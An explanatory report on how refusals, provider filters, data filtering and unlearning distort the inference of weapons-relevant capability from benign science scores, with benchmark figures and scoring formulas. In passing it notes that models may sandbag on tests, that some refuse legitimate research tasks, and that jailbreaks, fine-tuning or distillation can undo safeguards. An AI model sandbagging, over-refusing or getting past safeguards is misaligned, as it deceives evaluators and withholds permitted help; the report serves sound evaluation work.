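# How refusals, data filtering and unlearning distort the inference from benign research skill to weapons-relevant capability

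## What is inferred from benign research skill, and which safeguards interfere?

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test whether large language models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. That ability is difficult to test directly, so some of the evidence comes from harmless scientific tasks. A model that can plan a routine cloning experiment and find the fault in a failed one probably has much of the skill that dangerous work requires. A score on harmless tasks, used this way, is a *benign proxy*. The *hazardous domain* is the weapons-relevant part of biology or chemistry that the assessor wants to know about.

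Developers use *safeguards* to make their models less useful for weapons-relevant work. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, screen traffic with separate filter programs, remove hazardous text from the training data, or alter a finished model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of knowledge. A safeguard that works as intended lowers performance in the hazardous domain without affecting ordinary science, so benign research skill becomes a weaker proxy for weapons-relevant capability.

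Refusals can make it hard to infer weapons-relevant capability from benign research skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested eight leading models on three laboratory-biology tasks, with ten attempts at each. On one task, writing code for a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a perfect 1 on every attempt, while human experts averaged 0.20. Sonnet 4.6 refused all ten attempts at another task, which was dual-use, meaning that its answer could serve a legitimate scientist or an attacker. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, never refused on any task.

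Counting refusals as wrong answers gives Sonnet 4.6 a zero on the dual-use task, whatever it is able to do. Its record on the robot task suggests that it might have done well. But models in general did worst on the dual-use task, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the lack of any published protocol for it, so a high score on the robot task does not establish dual-use ability either.

### Why assessors use harmless tasks at all

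Nobody can ethically ask a model, or a volunteer working with one, to complete a weapons project to see whether it succeeds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it by using stand-in tasks that come close to the ability in question.

Test questions about dangerous pathogens are difficult to publish because, together with their answers, they could help would-be attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard written in consultation with 23 experts, advises developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports and to show them to an independent third party. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) uses 107 biology tasks to test when models refuse, but only two of the tasks were released, so outsiders cannot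 rerun it as they could an open test of general biology.

Measuring hazardous capability directly also takes a lot of expert time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) states that a direct measurement would pair realistic high-risk requests with expert answers, but it uses a more limited method. Even for the three computer-based tasks in *ABC-Bench*, the human comparison took 175 hours of expert time. After all that work, the model may still refuse many of the questions in a hazardous test.

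Dangerous work rests on ordinary science, which is a better argument for the benign proxy than convenience. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. They classify 3,469 of the questions as prerequisite science, which they regard as the part a non-expert attacker lacks, and only 304 as specific to hazards. Ranking the models on those 304 alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the whole set (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order), though scores were 3.8 percentage points lower on average. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because 265 of the 304 questions are chemistry and all the models ran with their commercial safeguards on. Whether general skill predicts hazardous skill closely enough to rely on is a separate statistical question. Vaccaro and colleagues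 suggest that a stand-in task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks before anyone extends it to dissimilar ones, which is a fairly lenient bar.

### What a low score on hazardous questions can mean

The low score may be accurate because the model's training data held little on the subject or because the problem is too hard for it. In that case, a benign proxy that suggested higher capability was misleading.

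The model may also have the knowledge and decline to give it. *Refusal* can be partial or complete, and refusal policies differ greatly between models. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set differed only in how dangerous the target protein or its source organism was. Rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. On the most dangerous prompts, nine of the 18 models that they classed as frontier systems also tended to hedge and then help anyway, which a simple count of refusals misses. A model's refusal rate also doesn't show how much it could do if it answered. Across the 32 models in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the measured risk of the biological sequences that the models produced.

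Lastly, the model may have the knowledge but not show it in testing. The tester may have prompted the model badly or withheld a tool it needed, or a safeguard may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a model may underperform on purpose during a test. Testers call getting a model's best performance out of it *elicitation*, and McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers of published reports often cannot tell whether a poor result reflects weak ability, weak elicitation, or safeguards that nobody tried to get past.

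These explanations can be true at the same time. A model might know half of the answer to a question, decline to give most of that half, and give the rest in a muddled form.

### Deployed performance and latent capability

Two quantities keep the explanations apart. *Deployed performance* is what a model scores with all its safeguards in place. *Latent capability* is what the same model can do once its safeguards are switched off or undone. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* contains a simple way to put numbers on both:

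effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. Accuracy is the model's score on a question set such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The "safety gap" is the difference in the product of compliance rate and accuracy between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

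Suppose a model answers 80% of knowledge questions correctly and complies with 5% of harmful requests (both figures are invented). Multiplying the two gives an effective capability of 0.04. If its refusals were removed so that it complied with 95% of harmful requests, and its knowledge stayed the same, the product would rise to 0.76, entirely because the model would be more willing to answer. Data filtering and unlearning lower accuracy instead, so they can reduce the product even in a model that answers every request. They cannot reduce it to 0.04 in such a model, because WMDP questions have four options, and a model with no hazardous knowledge would still score about 0.25 by guessing. The formula is also crude because a model can recognise the right option in a multiple-choice test and still be unable to write a usable answer.

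A threat assessment most needs to measure latent capability, meaning what a determined adversary could get out of the model, because users may find a way around a safeguard that the developer did not find before release. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only on the safeguarded version makes a model look less dangerous than it may turn out to be. But Jin and colleagues argue that measuring knowledge alone overstates risk, because a model may have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it. This is a reason to measure deployed performance too, as McCaslin and colleagues also recommend, since the difference between latent capability and deployed performance shows how much the safeguards hold back.

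Latent capability is also hard to measure. Evaluators usually test a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply, without the training that makes it refuse. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards scored higher than the helpful-only version on two chemical and biological tests, and they suggest that helpful-only training may damage a model's abilities. A helpful-only score is therefore best read as a lower bound on latent capability.

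### Where each safeguard acts

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In *pretraining*, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The model gains most of its knowledge of biology and chemistry at this stage. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports 501.3 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion text fragments. *Pretraining data filtering* removes hazardous documents or sequences before this stage, so that the model never learns from them. A developer may report filtering without having removed such text. The filters that Reflection AI describes removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, which would not have kept out weapons-relevant text, and the company leaves filters for particular harms to future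 models.

The developer then *fine-tunes* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. Part of this training has the model imitate example answers, and part is reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. *Refusal training* happens at this stage. Reflection AI trained a separate safety version of its model, rewarded it for answering harmless requests and for refusing or redirecting harmful ones, and later merged it with a version trained for skill. Reinforcement learning raised the safety version's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and the merger then partly reversed both changes. Such training rewards the model based on whether it answers and isn't designed to remove knowledge.

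*Unlearning* also changes the weights of a trained model, but it aims to remove knowledge. The developer chooses a *forget domain*, the knowledge the model should lack, and a *retain domain*, the knowledge it should keep, and adjusts the weights until performance falls on the first and holds on the second. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) contrasts this with refusal training, describing unlearning as editing the weights until the model no longer contains the hazardous material. However, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that a lower WMDP score does not show that the ability is gone, and McCaslin and colleagues note that an adversary may be able to retrieve supposedly unlearned knowledge.

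The last stage is *serving*, when the finished model runs on the provider's computers and answers users over the internet. Here the company can add a *provider filter*, a separate classifier that blocks requests or answers before the user gets a reply. The filter doesn't change the model, but it can dominate the results of a test. Wintermute and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of legitimate research tasks, and 44% were refused. The model itself declined only 4%, and the filter blocked the other 40% before the model processed them. Some blocks return no message. Jin and colleagues got empty replies from commercial services on up to 78.6% of turns, depending on the model, and attribute them mainly to filtering. Users can avoid the provider filter with an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, by running it on their own machines.

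### Jailbreaks, fine-tuning and what "undone" means

A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to answer something its developer trained it to refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can work even when the user can reach the model only through a website. Fine-tuning can also be used as an attack, because the same technique that trains a model to refuse can remove its refusals. This requires access to the weights or a provider that lets customers fine-tune its model. McCaslin and colleagues judge many existing safeguards to be brittle enough for a moderately sophisticated person to get around.

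The phrase "switched off or undone" in the definition of latent capability thus covers different amounts of work. A developer can switch off a provider filter and test again the same afternoon. Removing refusals takes a jailbreak, some fine-tuning or a helpful-only version. Unlearning and data filtering can't be switched off, so the tester has to train the model until the ability comes back. At some point that training stops recovering a suppressed ability and starts teaching a new one, particularly where the developer kept the material out from the beginning, but there is no sharp line between the two. Stating the *recovery effort*, meaning the computing, data and skill it took to bring the ability back, is more informative than declaring the ability present or absent.

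### Overstating and understating the risk

An assessor who infers hazardous capability from benign research skill may overstate the risk. This happens when a model does well in general biology and the assessor credits it with similar skill in the hazardous domain, even though filtering or unlearning has left a real gap in its knowledge there. The result is needless restrictions, some of which fall on researchers doing legitimate work.

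An assessor who takes a low score on hazardous tasks at face value may understate the risk if the model still has the knowledge and someone will eventually get past its refusals. Safeguards can cause the same error by lowering scores on the benign tasks used as a proxy. Wintermute and colleagues took their routine tasks from published research, and the sixteen systems they tested, each a model plus the software that runs it as an agent, refused between 7% and 74% of them. A proxy that includes such tasks will be too low for the most cautious systems, and so will any estimate of hazardous skill based on it. For an open-weight model, the mistake may be permanent because the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

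## How well does general scientific skill predict hazardous skill?

A benign proxy works only if models that do better at ordinary science also do better in the hazardous domain. Researchers check this by giving a set of models both kinds of test and calculating the rank correlation, which is 1 if the tests rank the models in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation is high for multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. It is lower and much less certain for the open-ended answers that commercial models give with their safeguards on.

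### A single score for general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety actually measure a model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and commonsense reasoning. They then rescaled each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because of its units.

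They then ran a *principal component analysis* on the table to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so one number per model, the capabilities score, summarised most of the differences in their results on the twelve benchmarks. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the score on each safety benchmark.

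One of those benchmarks was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Hazardous knowledge rose with general capability, at rank correlations of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they inverted the scores so that a higher number meant a safer model. For comparison, their paper gives an average correlation of 0.675 between ordinary capability benchmarks, and 0.815 between American students' scores on the SAT and ACT mathematics exams. One could therefore predict a model's hazardous biology score from its general ability about as well as a student's score on one of those exams from the other.

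Refusals probably had little effect on this result. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that WMDP questions are mostly benign in themselves and that models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also takes whichever of the four options the model rates most probable as its answer, so even a model inclined to refuse gets a score. The correlations in *Safetywashing* are therefore close to correlations between two measures of knowledge. The general tests are largely multiple-choice, as is WMDP, so a model that is good at the format will score higher on both.

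Later work on ordinary benchmarks has found the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The correlation was almost as high for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics (0.68), as for pairs from the same category (0.79). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treated 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 like people taking a set of intelligence tests. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight of the benchmarks were positive, the pattern that led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence.

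*A Blind Spot in Alignment* also finds this pattern in the sequences that models generate. Its audit of 32 models used the rate at which each model produced valid biological sequences as a proxy for skill, and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between that rate and the predicted hazard of the output. Some of this correlation may come from the scoring itself, if malformed sequences are unlikely to count as hazardous.

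### Why the high correlations can mislead

Scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the models tested differ enough in capability. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The panel in *Safetywashing* also mixed very small models with large ones. An assessor usually has the harder job of comparing several strong models released within about a year of each other, and a correlation across the whole range is weak evidence of how well the proxy works for that comparison.

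Correlations measured on only a few models can also be unreliable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Among their first nine models, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, had a correlation of 0.85 with the rate at which a model correctly recognised harmless agent behaviour as harmless. With 20 models the correlation was 0.16. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

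"General skill" can also mean several things. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge exam (83.3 and 82.3), but 20.0 and 60.0 on GAIA, a test of agentic work. With a knowledge exam as the benign proxy, the two models would look about equally worrying, but with agentic tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would look much more so. The scores alone don't show which proxy is closer to the skill a weapons project needs.

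Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis in which the first component captured about half of the variation among models, and offers two explanations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both. Epoch AI finds a bit of evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second component, on which Anthropic's models stand out for being good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at advanced mathematics.

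The reliability of the benign proxy depends on which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, general skill brings hazardous skill with it, and a developer would struggle to hold one down while raising the other. If the contingent explanation is right, developers have no commercial reason to develop hazardous skill and some reason to remove it, so the historical correlation could break for any model whose developer tries to break it. There is some direct evidence of transfer. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a weaker model on a stronger model's harmless chemistry answers closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry performance between the weaker model and an unrestricted frontier one. Most of the gap remained, so the truth may lie between the two explanations.

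### Knowledge, defence and harm as separate measurements

The most detailed recent evidence on commercial models comes from *FUSE*, in which Jin and colleagues tested twelve models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi) released over 41 months. They measured each model's knowledge, its resistance to attempts to extract hazardous help, and how usable its answers were when it did answer.

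They estimated knowledge from 3,773 four-option questions using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability on the same scale. The chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right. A question's difficulty, b, comes from the share of the twelve models that got it right. If that share is 62.5%, halfway between guessing and certainty, b is 0. A model with an ability of 0 then has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, compared with 80% for an ability of 1 and 34% for an ability of −2. The method finds the ability that makes a model's whole record of right and wrong answers most likely, and gives a standard error for each estimate, which raw accuracy alone does not. Ranking the models by ability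 or by raw accuracy gave almost identical orders (the rank correlation was 0.986 in biology and 1.000 in chemistry). Wrong, empty and unreadable replies all counted as errors, so a refusal lowers a model's estimated knowledge.

The defence score comes from 298 scenarios in which an automated adversary held a five-round conversation with each model. A judge model rated how well the tested model resisted, from 0 to 100. An empty reply earned nearly full marks, so the score reflects the whole commercial service, including any provider filter. The harm score comes from 200 open-ended technical questions given to each model. The judge rated how usable the answers were, counting only the questions the model answered.

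The rank correlations between the three measures were all positive and none was strong:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and defence | 0.557 | 0.022 to 0.875 | 0.062 |
| Knowledge and harm | 0.469 | −0.217 to 0.852 | 0.127 |
| Defence and harm | 0.326 | −0.283 to 0.782 | 0.299 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the three measures are not redundant. This seems right for knowledge and defence, because Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same estimated knowledge (0.01 apart on the ability scale) but were 29.7 points apart on defence. The correlations are weaker evidence. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be distinguishable from chance, and the interval for knowledge and harm runs from slightly negative to very strongly positive.

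The harm score is also the weakest of the three as a measure of hazardous skill. Of the 200 questions, 150 came from benchmarks of laboratory safety and laboratory protocols, and only 50 from WMDP. Three human experts scored a sample of the answers 18.4 points lower on average than the judge model did, and their ranking agreed only moderately with the judge model's (0.63). The models' average harm scores were all within 8.6 points of one another, which leaves little variation for knowledge to predict. Still, strong defence did not go with less harmful answers. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the highest defence score (99.6) and had the highest harm score (77.96).

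### General questions against hazard-specific ones

Most of the knowledge test is prerequisite science, so the overall score is close to a benign proxy. Jin and colleagues therefore compared it with two narrower scores, one on the 304 hazard-specific questions and another on 138 that they class as enabling or directly relevant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each, the defence score, and the share of adversarial conversation turns that got an empty response.

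| Model | All 3,773 | 304 hazard-specific | 138 enabling | Defence | Empty turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.7 | 96.3 | 28.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 67.4 | 95.8 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 73.9 | 94.4 | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.6 | 74.7 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 65.9 | 99.6 | 78.6% |
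| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.1 | 74.0 | 65.2 | 99.6 | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 68.1 | 89.9 | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 65.9 | 60.2 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 66.3 | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.5 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 76.2 | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 65.3 | 0.0% |

General skill overstates hazard-specific knowledge for every model but GPT-4o, and for all twelve on the enabling questions. The average shortfall in hazard-specific knowledge grows from 3.8 points on the 304 questions to 9.7 on the 138 enabling questions, where Claude 3 Haiku's reaches 16.8. Some of the shortfall may only mean that the narrower questions are harder, in which case a human chemist would also score lower on them. An assessor can allow for a constant difference in difficulty, but the shortfall also varies between models, which is more damaging to the proxy. Among the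 recent releases, it ranges from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 14.8 for Kimi-K3.

Those differences change the models' ranking. GPT-5.5 leads on the full test, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads on both narrower ones. The rank correlation with the full test is 0.93 for the 304 questions and about 0.83 for the 138 (calculated from the table). Without the three weakest models, the second figure drops to about 0.6. This is again the effect of a varied panel, since including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which comes last on every measure, raises the correlation but doesn't help to compare GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the reshuffling must also be noise, because a score on 138 questions has a standard error of about four points.

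Even the hazard-specific questions are quite different from weapons work. By the paper's classification, 277 of the 304 concern biosafety, chemical safety or toxicology. A close match between scores on general science and on this set is weaker evidence about weapons-relevant skill than it first appears, because much of the set tests what any careful laboratory scientist would know.

Safeguards may also account for part of the gap. The five models with defence scores above 94 lost an average of 12.1 points between the full test and the enabling questions, while the other seven lost 7.9. We would expect this difference if some safeguards affected answers on the knowledge test and lowered the scores of the best-defended models. But twelve models are too few to show that the difference is real, and the paper doesn't report how many knowledge questions each service left unanswered.

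### Why safeguards are a confounder

An assessor might fit a straight line relating hazardous scores to general skill across a panel of models, then use the slope to predict the next model's hazardous score. The slope will be a wrong estimate of how latent capability grows if there is a confounder, meaning a third factor that varies with general skill and also independently changes the hazardous score. Safeguards are designed to lower hazardous scores, so they are a confounder if more capable models tend to get stronger safeguards.

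In *FUSE*, models with more knowledge tend to have higher defence scores. The correlation is 0.557, and it barely changes, to 0.545, when the calculation leaves out scenarios that produced no visible reply at all. The trend is clearer within companies. The defence score of OpenAI's models rose from 65.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 96.3 for GPT-5.5, and the share of empty turns rose from zero to 28%. Among Anthropic's models, empty turns rose from 0.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to nearly 80% for the two latest Opus models. This makes commercial and regulatory sense, because a developer has most reason to restrict the model it thinks could do the most damage.

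The pattern isn't universal. DeepSeek's models gained knowledge too, but their defence scores stayed below 75. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* found a positive correlation (0.47) between refusal and hazardous output among models that refused at most 90% of requests. It suggests that more capable models trigger more partial refusals and still produce plausible sequences when they comply. However, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models take unsafe actions as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. These studies measure different kinds of safety on different sets of models, and developers' policies have changed since 2024. They all show that safeguards vary a great deal. *BioTIER* (2026) put dangerous biology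 questions to 52 frontier models and found that compliance rates spanned more than 90 percentage points.

So the size of the distortion depends on which models are in the panel. The omitted-variable formula from regression analysis gives it exactly:

fitted slope = true slope + (effect of safeguards on the score × slope of safeguards on general skill)

The fitted slope is b = β + γδ, where β is how much the latent hazardous score rises for each point of general skill and γ is how much the score changes for each unit of safeguard strength. The factor δ is how much safeguard strength rises for each point of general skill, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of general skill. Since γ is negative, the fitted slope is too low when more capable models have stronger safeguards and too high when they have weaker ones. When safeguards don't vary with skill, δ is zero and the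 fitted slope is correct, even if the safeguards are strong.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the slope is meant to describe. If developers add safeguards because a model is capable, the flatter slope correctly describes how deployed models behave under current policies. It is wrong only as a description of latent capability.

### Five invented models

Suppose five models score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on general skill, and each model's latent hazardous score is 10 plus 0.8 times its general skill. The developers leave the two weakest models unguarded and guard the other three more heavily as skill rises.

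| General skill | Latent hazardous score | Points lost to safeguards | Deployed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 | 58 | 5 | 53 |
| 70 | 66 | 15 | 51 |
| 80 | 74 | 25 | 49 |

Safeguards remove points one for one, so γ is −1. Multiplying each model's distance from the average general skill (−20, −10, 0, 10 and 20) by the points it lost and adding the results gives 650. Dividing that by the sum of the squared distances, 1,000, gives δ = 0.65. The fitted slope is therefore 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15, and the fitted line is 40 + 0.15 × general skill.

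Suppose a sixth model has a general skill of 90. The line predicts a hazardous score of 53.5, but the model's latent score is 82. An assessor who trusted the line would conclude that hazardous ability had nearly levelled off, when in fact it had grown at the same rate throughout and only the safeguards had changed.

The same data can also lead to the opposite mistake. An assessor who fits the line to the first two models, which have no safeguards, gets the correct latent slope of 0.8. For the model at 80, that line predicts 74, which is correct for its latent capability but 25 points above its deployed performance of 49. A regulator who used 74 to judge what ordinary users can get from the service would overstate the service's current risk.

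Common checks on the fit would not reveal the first mistake. The line through all five models explains about 32% of the variation in deployed scores, which would exceed the 25% threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest for a stand-in task. The rank correlation between general skill and deployed score is 0.3, while the rank correlation between general skill and latent score is exactly 1. Someone who saw only the 0.3 might reasonably conclude that general skill hardly predicts hazardous skill.

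### Correcting for safeguards

The standard remedy is to include the confounder in the regression. In the invented example, a regression on both general skill and points lost to safeguards returns the slope of 0.8 exactly. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* similarly calculated a *partial* rank correlation for real models, which removes from two measures whatever a third can predict and then correlates what is left. After controlling for refusal rate, the correlation between generating skill and hazardous output was 0.821, the same to two decimal places as without the control. Refusals hardly distorted the relationship in that panel, probably because most of the models almost never refused.

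A refusal rate only partly measures safeguards. It misses filters that return an empty reply, unless the tester counts those replies. It also misses data filtering and unlearning, because a model that lacks the knowledge gives a wrong answer without refusing. Refusal-corrected scores, which measure accuracy only on the questions a model answered, have the same problem. Data filtering can also create a gap between filtered and unfiltered models that widens with model size, which would flatten the slope of hazardous skill against general skill even if no model in the panel refused a question.

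Safety scores can mislead in the other direction, because a weak model can look well safeguarded. Wang and colleagues used a benchmark that scores a model by how much of a harmful task it completes, without scoring refusals separately. The safest of the 18 models they compared was Llama-3.1-8B, with a safety score of 0.89 out of 1, but it was also among the weakest on graduate-level science questions, at 30.4%. It may have declined the harmful tasks or been unable to do them. If it was unable, an assessor who treated the 0.89 as safeguard strength would get the corrected slope wrong again.

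It is safer to measure latent capability directly by testing versions of at least some of the strongest models without safeguards. Fitting the line to older, unguarded models avoids the confounder but assumes that the relationship stays linear well beyond the range where anyone has checked it. The invented example was built with that assumption, so it does not test it.

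## What does a refusal do to a test score?

To correct a test score for safeguards, a tester needs the model's refusal rate. That means deciding what counts as a refusal and how to score a question the model declined. Benchmarks differ on both points, so two published scores for the same model may not be comparable.

### Blocks, refusals and partial answers

If a provider filter stops a request, the tester gets an error code, a stock message or an empty reply. Wintermute and colleagues identified these blocks by the fixed wording or status code that each provider uses. If the model itself declines, it replies in ordinary prose, and a person or another model has to read the reply and classify it.

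When a filter blocks a request, we also can't tell whether the model would have answered it. For example, GPT-5.5 refused 4% of all attempts at the routine tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, but the filter stopped another 40% before they reached the model. GPT-5.5 therefore refused about one in fifteen of the requests it received.

Many replies fall between a plain refusal and a full answer. Weidener and colleagues sorted responses to their protein-design prompts into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance with explicit caveats, indirect refusal (which deflects or answers a different question), direct refusal, and no usable response. Full compliance made up 52.8% of responses and partial compliance 15.8%. Counting only direct and indirect refusals gives a refusal rate of 30.2%. Adding the partial and unusable responses raises it to 47.3%.

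Some developers now train models to give partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. The newer training judges the answer instead. The model learns to choose between answering directly, declining with a suggested alternative, and a *safe-completion*, which stays at a high level and leaves out operational detail. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward for each answer is

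reward = helpfulness × safety

with both factors between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed, dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1 (all invented figures). The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training on 620 prompts related to biological risk, using two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Graders also rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse.

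Answering in general terms instead of refusing is good for users but makes capability harder to measure. Suppose an open question is worth ten marks, three for the general approach and seven for specific quantities and conditions. A model that knows the full answer but stays general gets three marks. Its response isn't counted as a refusal, so its 30% score looks the same as that of a model that doesn't know the specifics. Multiple-choice questions are less affected because choosing an option leaves no room for a general answer.

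Grading rules determine whether a vague or partial answer counts as a refusal. In *BioTIER*, a jury of three models counts a reply as a refusal if it gives generic or related information instead of what the user asked for. Liu and colleagues count a partial answer as a refusal only if the model cites safety concerns, so a vague answer that gives no reason counts as a weak answer.

### Three ways to score

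Let r be the share of questions the model refused and a its accuracy on the ones it answered. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of (1 − r)a. Leaving them out gives a, the *refusal-corrected score*. The third approach reports a range, because the model might have got none of the refused questions right or all of them:

(1 − r)a ≤ score if the model had answered everything ≤ (1 − r)a + r

Suppose a model refuses 35 of a test's 100 questions and gets 70% of the other 65 right, which is 45.5 correct answers on average. Its score is 45.5% if refusals count as wrong and 70% if they are left out. If it had answered every question, it would have scored between 45.5% and 80.5%. This range is as wide as the refusal rate, here 35 points, however many questions the test has.

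Counting refusals as wrong can be reasonable. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts them as wrong so that every model has the same denominator and none can raise its score by skipping hard questions. This suits an exam, where someone who doesn't answer hasn't shown that they know the answer. It also suits a measurement of deployed performance, since a user who gets a refusal gets no help. But the resulting score is only a lower bound on latent capability.

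The refusal-corrected score is closer to what a threat assessor wants, but it rests on an assumption. Write q for the accuracy that the model would have had on the refused questions. Its score on the whole test would then be (1 − r)a + rq, and the refusal-corrected score differs from that by

a − [(1 − r)a + rq] = r(a − q)

The error is zero only if the model refused nothing or would have done as well on the refused questions as on those it answered. In the example, if the model would have got 40% of the refused questions right, its full score would be 59.5%, so the refusal-corrected 70% is 10.5 points too high. If it would have got 90% right, its full score would be 77%, so 70% is 7 points too low.

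The range needs no assumption about q, but it is only valid if the answered questions show what the model can do, which partial answers don't. A model that answers every question vaguely has r = 0, so the range shrinks to a single number that understates what the model can do.

### When the refused questions differ from the rest

Some models refuse hazardous items more often than benign ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to say whether biological sequences were hazardous, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences and 6.6% of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the benign ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of either.

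Dropping refused items from the score changes what the test measures. If a test had 100 toxin sequences and 100 benign ones, Opus 4.8's refusal rates would leave about 24 toxin sequences and 93 benign ones, making the test about four-fifths benign. A refusal-corrected score on hazardous questions can therefore become close to a second benign proxy. It may then agree well with the original benign proxy, and an assessor could take that agreement as evidence that the proxy works.

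The direction of the error on a capability test is harder to predict. If the refused questions are the most specialised ones, the model would probably have done worse on them than on the ones it answered, and the refusal-corrected score is too high. But a filter that reacts to alarming words may block easy questions that happen to contain them, so the score could be too low. Without other evidence about q, the results support only the range.

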